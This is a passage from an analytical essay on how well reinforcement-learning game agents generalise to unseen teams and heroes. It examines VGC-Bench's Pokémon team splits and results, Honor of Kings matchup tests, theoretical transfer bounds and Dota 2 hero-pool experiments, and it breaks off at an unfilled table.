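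Nesting the training sets makes both of the benchmark's team tests possible. If $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the set of teams that agent $k$ trained with, the performance test uses teams from the intersection $\bigcap_k\mathcal{C}_k$, which all the agents trained with, and the generalisation test uses teams outside the union $\bigcup_k\mathcal{C}_k$, which none of them trained with. The union of the four nested sets is just the set of 64. Four unrelated sets of the same sizes could cover 85 different teams and have none in common, which would leave no teams for the performance test. However, a performance test that compares all four agents at once can use only one team, the one the specialist trained with.

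Angliss and colleagues set aside 72 teams for the generalisation test, up from four in the 2025 version of the paper, which raises the number of matchups from 16 to 5,184. They call the 72 teams "out-of-distribution", but if they picked them at random from the same collection as the training teams, the test is in-distribution in the sense that Kirk and colleagues use. It would not show how the agents handle a style of team that the collection lacks.

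Behaviour cloning also complicates the claim that these teams are new. The agents in this test began as copies of a policy that had learned from human battles on Showdown, where players can use any published tournament team. Angliss and colleagues describe filtering those battles by the players' ratings and by who won, but not by team, so the cloned policy may have seen humans play some of the 72 teams. All four agents share that starting point, so the comparison between them is still fair, but "held out" means only that the agents did not use the teams in reinforcement learning.

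### Near-duplicates

Pokémon players copy successful teams and change a move or an item, so a held-out team may be almost the same as a training team. To check this, Angliss and colleagues scored the similarity between the 72 teams and the training teams from 0 to 1. The score counts shared species and compares each shared Pokémon's item, moves, ability, Tera type and stats.

| Training run | Mean similarity | Minimum | Maximum |
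|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.508 | 0.268 | 0.946 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.221 | 0.947 |
| 3 | 0.530 | 0.221 | 0.948 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.260 | 0.947 |
| 5 | 0.526 | 0.238 | 0.948 |

No two teams were identical, and Angliss and colleagues argue that a mean similarity of about 0.5 makes the test legitimate. The mean is only partly reassuring, because in every run at least one held-out team was nearly a copy of a training team, and the table doesn't show how many were. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether the figures cover every pair of teams or only each held-out team's closest match. The minimum of at least 0.22 suggests closest matches, because two tournament teams often have no species in common, and such pairs would presumably score close to 0.

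A few near-duplicates do little harm, but many can inflate a score considerably. Suppose an agent wins 65% of games with near-duplicates of its training teams and 52% with teams that are new to it. Its average is 54.2% if 12 of the 72 held-out teams are near-duplicates and 58.5% if 36 are, although it is no better with new teams in the second case. Near-duplicates also exaggerate the benefit of training on more teams, because an agent trained on 64 teams is much more likely than an agent trained on one to have practised with a near-copy of a given held-out team.

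Deleting every near-duplicate would make the test unlike real tournaments, which are full of them and require players to handle them well. Keeping them and reporting the win rate separately for held-out teams at different distances from the training set would be more informative. The similarity score is only a rough guide to how differently two teams play. A few points of speed can change which Pokémon moves first, and with it the whole plan, while two teams with no species in common may follow the same strategy.

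The 72 held-out teams also test different things for different agents. For an agent that practised with 64 teams, many of them are probably new combinations of Pokémon it has already used. For the single-team specialist, they consist almost entirely of Pokémon it never controlled in self-play.

### What happened without mirror matches

A split also has to specify which training teams play each other. If each side draws its team independently from $n$ teams, a fraction $1/n$ of the games are mirror matches, in which both sides use the same team. With one team, every game is a mirror match. The share falls to 25% with 4 teams, 6.25% with 16 and about 1.6% with 64. VGC-Bench's software has an option to ban mirror matches, which is useful for studying the matchup between two particular teams.

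In the 2025 version of their paper, Angliss and colleagues reported that without mirror matches, an agent could learn to lose on purpose with one team and exploit the matchup when playing the other. They gave no data, and the 2026 version omits the finding, so it is unclear how often this happened or with which training method.

The result is plausible for self-play with two teams, A and B. Every game is then A against B, with the same policy on both sides, so the policy's average reward is 0 however often A wins. A policy that loses every game with B gets the same average reward as one that plays both teams well. Once B always loses, every action with B leads to the same reward of −1, so the algorithm has no evidence about which actions are better. In a mirror match, where both sides play B, one side has to win, and training makes its actions more likely. A researcher would miss the problem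 by looking only at the average over both teams, but would see it in separate win rates for A and B.

### How much can a new team cost?

An agent can't practise with every team, so it would be useful to have a limit on how badly it could do with a new one. Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, derive such limits for teams of agents that share a reward. They describe agent $i$ by a list of $d$ numbers, $c_i$, which says how much it has of each of $d$ abilities and sums to 1. Each agent also has an influence weight $a_i$, and the weights sum to 1. Their main assumption is that the team's reward in state $s$ is linear in the abilities:

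$$R(s)=\sum_i a_i\,\langle c_i\cdot W_R\,s\rangle .$$

Here $W_R\,s$ lists the reward that each ability would earn in that state, and the angle brackets denote the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by the agent's corresponding ability. The same rule gives the probability of each next state, so only the team's weighted average ability, $\bar c=\sum_i a_i c_i$, matters. For example, two opposite specialists with abilities $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and equal influence would be exactly equivalent to two all-rounders with abilities $(0.5,0.5)$ each.

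Now take the best policy for team $y$ and use it with team $x$. If the influence weights are the same, Mahajan and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best policy for $x$ is at most

$$2\;\frac{s_{max}+\gamma\,d\,V_{mid}}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\;\max_j\big|\bar c^{\,x}_j-\bar c^{\,y}_j\big| .$$

The last factor is the largest difference between the teams in any average ability. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, $s_{max}$ is the largest possible sum of the entries of $W_R\,s$, and $V_{mid}$ is half the highest total reward that team $y$ can expect from any state. The bound extends to several training teams, so a policy that treats each new team like the nearest training team loses at most an amount proportional to the distance between them. If the assumptions hold, a similarity audit should therefore report the closest training match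 for each held-out team, because the average over all pairs is not very informative.

The guarantee can be too loose to be useful. In a team of four equally influential agents with two abilities, replacing one specialist with its opposite changes each average ability by 0.25. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the reward is at most 1 per step, so that the discounted total is at most 100. With $s_{max}=1$ and $V_{mid}=50$, the formula allows a loss of about 5,050, although no policy could lose more than 100. The guarantee is informative only when the averages differ by less than about 0.005.

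Most of that looseness comes from the term with $V_{mid}$, which accounts for the team's effect on what happens next. If the team affects only the rewards, the term disappears and the bound in this example falls to about 50. Mahajan and colleagues found that the bound closely matched measurements in a small game of this type. In that game, agents gather fruit on an 8 × 8 grid, and the team determines how much each fruit is worth to each agent.

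Linear rewards describe Pokémon poorly, because much of a team's strength comes from combinations. For example, a Pokémon that summons rain is worth more beside one whose attacks get stronger in the rain. Mahajan and colleagues extend the result to rewards that change smoothly with the abilities, and then to rewards that depend on products of up to $k$ abilities. For products, their limit on how much a small change to one agent can alter the reward grows in proportion to $k\,2^k$, which is 8 for $k=2$ and 384 for $k=6$. They note that this is only an upper limit, but it fits the intuition that generalisation is hard when only the right combination works.

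### New combinations and new parts

Mahajan and colleagues also tested teams that differed from the training teams in controlled ways. In one game, four predators chase prey on a grid. Each predator has a strength, and a catch succeeds only if the attacking predators together are at least as strong as the prey. If they are too weak, the whole team may receive a penalty.

| Test | Strengths of the training teams | Strengths of the test teams |
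|---|---|---|
| New combinations | 2-3-2-3 and 1-2-1-2 | 1-1-2-3 and 1-1-1-3 |
| A strength never seen | 1-2-2-3, 1-1-2-2 and 1-3-2-1 | 1-1-1-4, 1-1-3-4 and 1-1-2-4 |

Some agents could see everyone's strength and others could not. With new combinations, seeing strengths improved test scores, most of all for QMIX and a similar algorithm, VDN. With the new strength of 4, the agents that saw strengths did slightly worse than those that did not. They had apparently learned what 1, 2 and 3 meant for their own decisions but not the general rule that strengths add up, so seeing a 4 made their decisions worse. Agents trained with MAPPO and a related method had a small generalisation gap but lower scores. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that these agents ignored the strengths.

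They then modified SMAC so that ten units of three types fought an identical army. In the easier version, agents trained on a mixture of teams with one, two or three types and were tested on eight other teams. In the harder version, agents trained only on teams with two types. For Protoss, 11 of the 14 test teams in this version had all three types and 3 had a single type. The agents had therefore seen every type and every pair of types in training, but never all three together.

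Win rates in the harder version were low, and information about the other units' types gave little advantage. The agents received each type as an arbitrary code, which contains no information about how the types resemble one another. When the units differed instead in accuracy or health, which vary along a scale, the information helped on the easier maps. This agrees with the order of difficulty that Kirk and colleagues propose. But failure to generalise only partly explains the low win rates, because changing the armies also made the battles much harder even with formations used in training.

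### Testing on a later version

A split by date means training an agent on teams from before a cut-off date and testing it on later ones. It is closest to what a player faces, and it prevents a cloned policy from having seen the test teams in old human games, provided those games have the same cut-off date. But the result is hard to interpret because an update can change several things at once. When new rules add Pokémon, as the official rules did in June 2026, later teams contain new parts, and players also combine the old parts differently to counter the new Pokémon.

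An update can also change what a familiar part does, which none of the other splits tests. If a move becomes weaker, an agent has to unlearn something that was correct in training, and a policy that recognises the move by name cannot detect the change. New parts are a problem for VGC-Bench's agents because their network represents each move, item and ability by a list of numbers learned in training. If an item appeared in no training game, its list would still hold its initial values.

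Researchers could separate these effects by running the old agent under the new rules three times: with old teams that are still legal, new teams made entirely of old parts, and teams that include new Pokémon. A drop in performance with the old teams would point to changed rules or changed opponents, and further drops would measure the effect of new combinations and new parts. For a fair comparison, all three tests would need the same opponent, already adapted to the new version.

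## What happens when the agent's character or its opponent's changes?

A rules update changes several things at once, and drawing new teams changes both sides. To find out which change hurts an agent, an experimenter has to keep one side fixed. *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this in a game where a "team" is a single character.

Honor of Kings is a mobile game similar to Dota 2, made by the Chinese company Tencent. Players control heroes, earn gold and experience by killing enemy units, and win by destroying the crystal in the other side's base. Wei and colleagues released a one-against-one version for research and left out the more popular team modes, which would have tested cooperation along with generalisation. Their version has 20 heroes, each with its own skills. A grid with the agent's hero in the rows and the opponent's in the columns has 20 × 20 = 400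 matchups, which they call tasks.

The main experiments cover one row and one column of this grid, which share the matchup of Diaochan, a mage, against another Diaochan. That makes 20 + 20 − 1 = 39 tasks. In the other 361, both heroes differ from the training matchup, so the main experiments don't test how the two kinds of change combine.

### Diaochan against everyone, everyone against Diaochan

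Wei and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO extends to teams. In training, it always controlled Diaochan against another Diaochan played by the game's built-in AI. The game's designers wrote that AI's rules separately for each hero, aiming for the standard of a Gold player, the third lowest of eight ranks. The trained policy then played 98 rounds per task with no further training, and Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with five training seeds.

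The agent won 90% of its games in the training matchup, where both sides played Diaochan. Its win rate fell sharply when it kept Diaochan but faced other heroes, and also when it controlled other heroes against Diaochan. Random variation can't explain these drops, since a 90% win rate measured over 98 rounds has a margin of error of about 6 points. The agent won no games when either side switched to Peiqinhu or Shangguanwaner.

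In the terms of the previous section, both tests use parts never seen. The agent's input includes each hero's identity number, but in training both numbers were always Diaochan's, so the network could not learn what any other number meant.

In the opponent test, the built-in AI has separate rules for each hero, so a new opposing hero plays differently and probably at a different level of skill. Some of the drop in performance may come from differences in the quality of these scripts.

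How much an agent's performance drops also depends on which hero it trained on. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues trained five agents, each on a mirror match with a different hero, and tested them on one another's heroes. The agents trained on Luna and Buzhihuowu did best against new opponents, and the one trained on Buzhihuowu did best when controlling new heroes. The second result is less impressive if the opponent stayed the same, as in the main experiment, because that agent would have faced only Buzhihuowu, one of the easiest heroes to beat when the built-in AI played it.

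### What the buttons do

A new opponent changes the problem the agent has to solve, and a new hero for the agent also changes what its buttons do. At each step, the policy chooses a button, such as "move", "normal attack" or "skill 1", and then any details that button needs, which can be a movement direction, a skill direction or a target. Every hero has the same buttons, but "skill 1" does something different for each.

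Heroes can differ in how their skills are aimed as well as in the size of their effects. In *Mini Honor of Kings* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which has 20 heroes, Diaochan's third skill needs a particular unit as its target, but Di Renjie's needs a direction. Di Renjie's normal attack also reaches a third further than Diaochan's. A policy trained only on Diaochan has learned to choose a target after pressing "skill 3" and has never had a reason to choose a direction. When it plays Di Renjie, it will also stand too close to the enemy.

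Such an agent could lose every match even if it has learned when to retreat and when to attack a turret, because it presses the wrong buttons for the new hero. A zero-shot win rate can't distinguish this agent from one with no strategy that carries over. A further test could give the agent a little practice with the new hero and compare it with an agent that starts from nothing. If the first agent improves much faster, it probably kept the strategy and had to relearn only the controls. Wei and colleagues did not run this comparison.

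### Training on five tasks

Wei and colleagues tried two remedies, multi-task training and distillation. In multi-task training, a single agent practises on five tasks instead of one. For the opponent test, the agent controlled Diaochan against Diaochan, Buzhihuowu, Luna, Ganjiangmoye and Zhongkui. For the character test, it controlled each of those five heroes against Diaochan. In distillation, five agents each learn one task, and a new network then learns to imitate all of them. Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of agent on all 20 tasks in the row or column, 15 of which were new.

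They report that both remedies gave similar gains and improved performance "in all the test tasks". But a few paragraphs later they write that the win rate was "constantly zero" on some tasks, and they give Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner as examples, both as the agent's character and as the opponent's. Neither hero was among the five used in training, so at most 13 of the 15 new tasks in each test can have improved. Their more cautious claim, that the remedies helped on "many tasks", is more accurate. Buzhihuowu, their example of a near-perfect result, was one of the five training heroes, so that result isn't evidence of generalisation.

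An unfair matchup can't explain the zeros on both sides. If Peiqinhu were so strong that no Diaochan could beat it, an agent controlling Peiqinhu against Diaochan should have won easily, but it won no games either. At least one zero in each pair must therefore come from how the agent played.

### Floors and ceilings

A task has a floor effect when it is so hard that every agent scores zero, which makes it impossible to tell a bad agent from a slightly better one. It has a ceiling effect when it is so easy that good and excellent agents both score close to 100%. In either case, an agent may improve a great deal without any change in its score.

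Suppose extra training multiplies an agent's odds of winning by 1.5. In an even matchup, its win rate rises from 50% to 60%, or about ten more wins in 98 rounds. In a matchup where it already wins 98% of rounds, its win rate rises to 98.7%, or less than one more win in 98 rounds.

Wei and colleagues provide trained opponents at several skill levels, in addition to the built-in AI. They show a Diaochan agent's progress against Buzhihuowu at different levels, and point out that testing against level 3 alone would give a poor picture of how the agent developed during training. An experimenter can pick the level at which agents win about half their games, because the score there responds most to a change in skill.

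*Hokoff* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later provided such a ladder, with eight levels for the one-against-one game and nine for a three-against-three version. The gaps in strength between levels are uneven. In the smaller game, level 4 beats level 3 in 97% of games, but level 3 beats level 2 in only 59%. In the larger one, levels 2 and 3 are equally strong. Qu and colleagues measured this with one fixed choice of heroes and warn that the figures may not hold for others, which is a problem for a ladder meant to test agents with many heroes.

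### Separating skill from the matchup

Even away from the floor and the ceiling, a raw win rate mixes the agent's skill with the balance of the matchup. A fall from 90% to 45% could mean that the agent plays the new matchup badly, or that the new matchup is simply harder. A specialist trained on exactly that matchup, and tested against the same opponent, shows what was achievable. Dividing by its win rate gives a relative score:

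$$\text{relative score}=\frac{\text{agent's win rate in the matchup}}{\text{specialist's win rate in the matchup}}$$

With invented numbers for a Diaochan agent facing four new heroes:

| Opposing hero | Agent | Specialist | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% | 0.90 |
| B | 57% | 95% | 0.60 |
| C | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| D | 0% | 0% | undefined |

The agent plays almost as well as anyone could against A but wastes a large advantage against B, even though its raw win rate is higher against B. Its zero against hero C is a real failure, but its zero against hero D is not evidence about generalisation, because D may be unbeatable with Diaochan. The Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner results need the same comparison with the best achievable win rate.

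The method needs a lot of computation. Wei and colleagues' agent took about 10 hours to converge on more than a thousand processor cores. At that rate, training specialists for all 400 tasks would take about 167 days, and training them for only the 39 tasks in the row and column would take about 16. The ratio is also unreliable when both win counts are small. If the specialist wins 4 rounds of 98 and the agent wins 2, the score is 0.5, and one more lucky win makes it 0.75. When both win rates are near 100%, the ratio still hides differences in skill, because 98% divided by 99% is close to 1.

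Qu and colleagues' results allow a real calculation of this kind, with a reference player in place of a specialist. They trained agents only on recorded games, 1,000 per training set, played by one of the models in their ladder. They also reported the recorded side's win rate in each kind of matchup, which can serve as the denominator. The training games always had the same heroes on both sides. In the tests, one side's heroes were drawn at random from a small pool of five heroes in the one-against-one game and two for each of three roles in the three-against-three game. The table gives the results for behaviour cloning against the easier opponents, averaged over three training seeds. The last column is calculated from the other two.

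| Game | Test | Cloned agent | Reference player | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | Training matchup | 33% | 50% | 0.66 |
| | New opposing heroes | 58% | 77% | 0.75 |
| | New heroes to control | 6% | 23% | 0.26 |
| Three against three | Training matchup | 48% | 50% | 0.96 |
| | New opposing heroes | 21% | 26% | 0.81 |
| | New heroes to control | 17% | 74% | 0.23 |

In the one-against-one game, the agent won far more often against unfamiliar heroes than against the one it faced in training. This was because its hero, Luban, does well against the rest of that pool, as the reference player's 77% win rate shows, and not because the agent had become better at the game. In the three-against-three game, the ratios show that the agent lost little of its skill against new opponents and most of it with new heroes, although its raw win rates were similar (21% and 17%).

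The 6% average probably overstates how well the agent played new heroes, because the pool of five includes Luban. If the agent won its usual 33% of games with Luban, those games alone would add 6.6 points to the average, so it must have won almost no games with the four new heroes. It failed even though all five are marksmen, who fight from a distance in roughly similar ways. This fits the idea that the controls are a large part of the problem, although the heroes' health, speed and range change as well. The heroes' similarity may also explain why new opponents did much less harm here than in Wei and colleagues' tests, which used a more varied set of 20 heroes.

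Qu and colleagues also trained agents on recorded games with varied heroes. They write that this improved performance substantially, but it did not reliably help when the amount and quality of the data were limited. When the cloned agent controlled varied heroes, its win rate rose from 17% to 57% in the three-against-three game but only from 6% to 8% in the one-against-one game. Against varied opponents in the three-against-three game, its win rate fell from 21% to 9%, and the other five algorithms tested there also did worse. One possible reason is that the recorded side had lost about three-quarters of those games, so the agents had few good examples to learn from.

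### Later versions of the environment

The newer Honor of Kings environments have mostly been used for other questions. Liu and colleagues designed theirs to need little computing power. Five heroes fight one computer-controlled dragon, and an agent can train in about 13 hours with four processor cores and one graphics card. The researchers score the damage the team inflicts instead of wins. This raises the maximum score, since an experimenter can give the dragon more health, but a team can still reach it. In the one setting where the heroes carried equipment, a simple hand-written strategy scored exactly 500,000, which looks like the dragon's full health.

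Liu and colleagues trained and scored the agents separately in each of seven settings, so the results do not test transfer, but they show why a reference is useful for scores other than wins. The learned policies inflicted up to 25,661 damage with a varied team of five heroes and up to 16,427 with five copies of Sun Wukong. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of the potential of varied teams, whose members can fill different roles and cooperate. However, the hand-written strategy scored 28,133 and 18,131 with the same teams, so the best learned policy reached 91% of the reference in both cases. The difference between the teams' scores comes almost entirely from how much damage each team can do, and there is no sign that the algorithms learned to use one team better than the other.

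Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-guided Pipeline for Distilling Featherweight AI Agents in Mobile MOBA Games*, compressed a large three-against-three agent into one small enough for a phone. They tested it with eight line-ups drawn from six heroes, so that one favourable team could not inflate the result. The small agent won 40.3% of games against the original, compared with 50.0% when the original played itself. They report only the average over the eight line-ups, which could hide a weakness with some of them.

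Some recent work has gone back to a single hero. The agent in *MOBA-VL* (2026), which combines a model that interprets video with one that chooses actions, controlled only the hero Daji against the game's own bots. Tencent's earlier five-against-five system learned to play 40 heroes, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). But it learned those heroes through practice, and the grid of 400 tasks was designed to test what an agent can do without practice.

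## What happens to playing strength as the number of training teams grows?

An agent's practice is limited, so each extra hero or team leaves less practice for the others. VGC-Bench measures the resulting loss of strength most directly. It compares agents trained on 1, 4, 16 and 64 teams by having them play one another in two tests. The performance test uses the one team that all of them trained on, and the generalisation test uses 72 held-out teams. Every game in the performance test is a mirror match, and the one-team agent spent all its self-play on that matchup.

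The results are averages over five training seeds, each with a different shared team. Angliss and colleagues ran 200 games per seed for each pair of agents, or 1,000 per pair, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points.

### The reversal

The entries in both tables are the row agent's win rates against the column agent. This is the performance test:

| Training teams | vs 1 | vs 4 | vs 16 | vs 64 |
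|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 69.9% | 74.0% | 69.8% |
| 4 | 30.1% | – | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| 16 | 26.0% | 40.6% | – | 64.4% |
| 64 | 30.2% | 32.8% | 35.6% | – |

And this is the generalisation test:

| Training teams | vs 1 | vs 4 | vs 16 | vs 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 40.5% | 37.5% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 59.5% | – | 45.3% | 42.2% |
| 16 | 62.5% | 54.7% | – | 43.6% |
| 64 | 66.9% | 57.8% | 56.4% | – |

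The specialist beats the 64-team agent in 69.8% of games with the shared team but in only 33.1% with unseen teams. $V$, the average result from the first section, falls from $2(0.698)-1=0.396$ to $2(0.331)-1=-0.338$. The two tests use the same networks and differ only in the teams.

Each agent also beats every agent that trained with more teams when they play with the shared team, but loses to all of them when they play with unseen teams. With unseen teams, each agent wins between 55% and 60% of its games against the agent that trained with a quarter as many teams. The last increase, from 16 to 64 teams, helped about as much as the one before, so there is no sign yet that the benefit runs out at 64 teams, though three increases are too few to fit a curve.

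Which agent is better depends on how often the shared mirror match comes up. If it makes up a fraction $q$ of the games and unseen teams make up the rest, the specialist breaks even with the 64-team agent when

$$0.698\,q+0.331\,(1-q)=0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx0.46.$$

Hardly any real setting has that many mirror matches with one particular team. Neither test matches a real tournament, where a player keeps a familiar team and meets many different opposing ones. A specialist might do better there than in the generalisation test, because it would have trained with its own team, but it might also do badly, because in self-play it only ever faced that team. Testing this would mean having each agent play its practised team against a range of others, then swapping sides so that neither gains from having the better team.

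The specialist's margin doesn't grow steadily as its opponents' training sets grow. With the shared team, it wins 69.9% of games against the 4-team agent, 74.0% against the 16-team agent and 69.8% against the 64-team agent. The last result is far from what we would expect if one number could describe each agent's strength with that team. The odds of winning would then multiply along the chain of agents: 2.32 to 1 for the specialist against the 4-team agent, 1.46 to 1 for the 4-team agent against the 16-team agent, and 1.81 to 1 for the 16-team agent against the 64-team agent. The product is about 6.1 to 1, which would give the specialist an 86% win rate against the 64-team agent instead of the measured 69.8%. The same calculation for the generalisation test predicts that the 64-team agent beats the specialist in 70% of games, close to the measured 66.9%.

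The order of the agents in the performance test is clear, but the differences in strength between them are not. Some of what makes the 4-team agent beat the 64-team agent must be useless against the specialist, which is plausible in a game where styles counter one another. The performance table therefore can't show how many rating points an agent loses with each fourfold increase in training teams.

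### The 2025 version

The 2025 version of the VGC-Bench paper used training sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams, with 100 games per pair of agents and only four held-out teams. The table shows how many of those games the agent with fewer training teams won.

| Pair (training teams) | Shared team | Unseen teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vs 3 | 79 | 55 |
| 1 vs 10 | 83 | 34 |
| 1 vs 30 | 92 | 33 |
| 3 vs 10 | 68 | 30 |
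| 3 vs 30 | 82 | 33 |
| 10 vs 30 | 60 | 55 |

The broad pattern is the same. The specialist beat the 30-team agent in 92 of 100 games with the shared team and in 33 with unseen ones. Here the specialist's margin with the shared team did rise steadily against agents trained on more teams. But with unseen teams, the agent trained on fewer teams narrowly won in two of the six pairs. The specialist beat the 3-team agent, and the 10-team agent beat the 30-team one. A 55–45 result in 100 games could easily be chance, and four held-out teams are a small sample. The 2026 experiment is much stronger evidence for the steady improvement.

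The two versions also summarise their results differently. The 2025 conclusion was that current methods "degrade significantly when scaling to multi-team generalization", which is an odd description of a table in which agents trained on 10 and 30 teams beat those trained on 1 and 3 on unseen teams. The later abstract instead reports that more training teams bring worse performance and easier exploitation but "improved generalization to unseen teams". The conclusion of the 2026 paper keeps the older sentence, so a reader who skips to the end gets the more negative account.

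### Worse at everything, or worse than a specialist?

A falling win rate against a specialist in the matchup it specialises in doesn't necessarily mean that an agent plays badly. Opponents that stay the same at every set size provide a second measure of the agent's strength. Two of the benchmark's baselines stay the same in this way: the cloned policy before any reinforcement learning, and a rule-based player that scores each move by factors such as type matchups, accuracy and remaining health.

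The 2025 version lists the results of every agent against both, using the teams for that set size. It has three agents that started from the clone at each size. Averaging over the three gives these win rates, each from 300 games:

| Training teams | Against the untrained clone | Against the rule-based player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 64% |
| 3 | 93% | 71% |
| 10 | 88% | 73% |
| 30 | 86% | 68% |

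Neither column shows a clear decline. An agent trained on 30 teams beat these opponents about as often as an agent trained on one. The comparison is imperfect because the rule-based player may handle some teams badly, which would inflate the win rates of agents trained on varied teams. The one-team average is also lowered by an agent that won only 38 of its 100 games against the rule-based player. Still, the figures suggest that agents trained on more teams kept most of their general competence and lost ground mainly to specialists.

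In 2025, the specialist, the best one-team agent, had a very large advantage in its own matchup. The untrained clone won 4 games of 100 against it, and the 30-team agent won 8 in the performance test. With that team, reinforcement learning gave the 30-team agent hardly any extra wins against the specialist, although the same training let it beat the clone in the great majority of games elsewhere.

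### Which training methods did best

Angliss and colleagues trained six kinds of agent by reinforcement learning, using three ways of choosing opponents and starting each from either a random network or the clone. The first way is ordinary self-play. In fictitious play, the opponent is picked uniformly at random from a pool of the agent's past versions. Double oracle also uses a pool of past versions, but it computes an equilibrium mixture from their results against one another, so it more often picks versions that are hard to beat.

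They then ranked all eleven baselines at each set size with Alpha-Rank, which produces a ranking from cross-play results. The table lists the ranks of the learned agents and the best rule-based player, with equal numbers marking ties.

| Agent | 1 team | 4 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, then self-play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Clone, then fictitious play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Clone, then double oracle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
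| Self-play from scratch | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Fictitious play from scratch | 6 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Double oracle from scratch | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Clone only | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Rule-based player | 7 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

The three agents that started from the clone took the top three places at every number of teams. The choice among self-play, fictitious play and double oracle mattered much less, and Angliss and colleagues call the differences between the clone-started agents negligible for 4, 16 and 64 teams. Fictitious play looked the most reliable of the three in the 2025 version of the experiment, and self-play looked the most reliable in the 2026 version, at least with one team. The three methods are probably about equally good, because the winner changed between versions.

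Starting from a clone of human play helps when there are many teams to learn. The clone was trained on games in which people used many different teams, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to discover the basic plan for each one. Without that start, fictitious play fell to eighth place with 64 teams, behind both the clone and the hand-written rules. With a single team, a good start matters less and the results are more erratic. In the 2025 one-team experiment, fictitious play from scratch beat the version that started from the clone 83–17, but with 30 teams it lost 33–67.

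The language-model player, built on a small open model with 8 billion parameters, ranked just above random play at every size. Angliss and colleagues did little to optimise it, so its rank isn't good evidence of what language models can do in this game.

### Why would more teams make an agent weaker with one of them?

The simplest explanation is a lack of practice with each team. In the 2026 paper, Angliss and colleagues write that each method had the same number of training teams and timesteps. That compares the methods with each other, and doesn't establish whether a 64-team run was longer than a one-team run. The 2025 appendix lists one set of training settings, with 5,013,504 timesteps in total and no larger figure for larger sets of teams. The budget was therefore probably the same for every set size, though this isn't certain.

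With a fixed training budget, the number of battles per team falls quickly as the training set grows. If a battle takes about ten decisions, a run has roughly 500,000 battles. The table shows how often the agent would use the shared team, and how often it would play the exact mirror match in the performance test, if each side draws its team independently from the training set.

| Training teams | Battles using the shared team | Battles in the tested mirror match |
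|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 4 | 125,000 | 31,250 |
| 16 | 31,250 | about 1,950 |
| 64 | about 7,800 | about 120 |

The 64-team agent would play the tested matchup about 120 times, compared with half a million for the specialist, so it is a little surprising that it wins as many as 30% of the games. Some of what it learns with other teams must carry over, and chance events in Pokémon also give the weaker player some wins.

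A second explanation is that the network is too small. Angliss and colleagues suspect that playing many teams is hard largely because the agent must predict how a battle will develop, and that a network may not have room for that complexity. Their policy network processes the twelve Pokémon with a three-layer Transformer, a standard design for relating items in a list. They propose adding search, in which the agent simulates future turns while it plays, so that it doesn't have to store every consequence in its weights. They present the small-network explanation as a guess and did not compare networks of different sizes.

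The strategies that suit different teams may also conflict. The agent uses one set of weights to play every team, so an update that makes it more patient with a defensive team may make it too patient with a fast one. The network can learn to treat the teams differently, but until it does, the updates from different teams partly cancel out.

The last possible explanation is how Angliss and colleagues chose the agents. They entered the highest-ranked agent at each size, which was clone-started self-play for 1, 4 and 64 teams and clone-started double oracle for 16. Comparing 16 teams with the other sizes therefore changes both the number of teams and the training method. This could explain why the specialist's margin was highest against the 16-team agent. It can't explain the main result, because the 1-team, 4-team and 64-team agents all used the same method and show the same reversal.

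### Wider hero pools in Dota 2

Two large projects outside Pokémon widened the pool of characters and measured the effect on training. Berner and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI Five with different numbers of heroes, up to 80. To compare the versions fairly, they tested them all on the smallest pool, which had five heroes. Like VGC-Bench's performance test, this favours the agents with the narrowest training.

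Training with more heroes slowed learning slightly. With 80 heroes, the agent reached given skill ratings at about 0.8 times the speed of the standard run with 17 heroes. Berner and colleagues estimate that the larger pool requires about 20% more training to reach the same level, although a speed of 0.8 strictly means 25% more. Eighty heroes make 24 million possible line-ups for one side, so the 80-hero agent had almost certainly never played the tested line-up, but it learned to play those five heroes from games in which they appeared in other line-ups.

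The experiment covered only early training, so the slowdown could get worse later. OpenAI's slow progress with up to 25 heroes suggests that it did. Early on, an agent learns things that are useful with any hero, such as walking to the right place and not dying to turrets. Later it has to learn how particular heroes interact, and that knowledge carries over less.

This could also reconcile the Dota result with VGC-Bench. The VGC-Bench agents start from a clone of human play, so they have the basics before reinforcement learning begins. Most of what self-play can add is knowledge of specific teams and matchups, and agents that train on many teams get less practice with each one. If that is right, a test would find that, early in training, extra teams reduce playing strength less for agents that start from scratch than for agents that start from the clone.

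Berner and colleagues also suggest that variety can help. Random line-ups vary the game from match to match, which may stop the agent from settling too early on a mediocre way of playing. Their five-hero run did play badly at first, but they attribute this to instability in that run.

### Forty heroes in Honor of Kings

Tencent's five-against-five agent, described in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), shows the penalty growing with the pool, and also a way round it. (MOBA is the genre that includes Dota 2 and Honor of Kings.) The researchers compared two ways of training with 20 and with 40 heroes. The baseline draws random line-ups from the start, as OpenAI did. The alternative has three phases:

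1. Divide the heroes into groups of ten, split each group into two balanced teams of five, and train a separate "teacher" network on each fixed matchup by self-play. Human match records show which line-ups are balanced.
2. Distil the teachers into one larger network. The student plays in the teachers' matchups and learns to copy their action probabilities and their estimates of how well the game is going.
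3. Continue training the student with random line-ups from the whole pool.

Each run used 320 graphics processors and 35,000 ordinary processors.

| Heroes | Method | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
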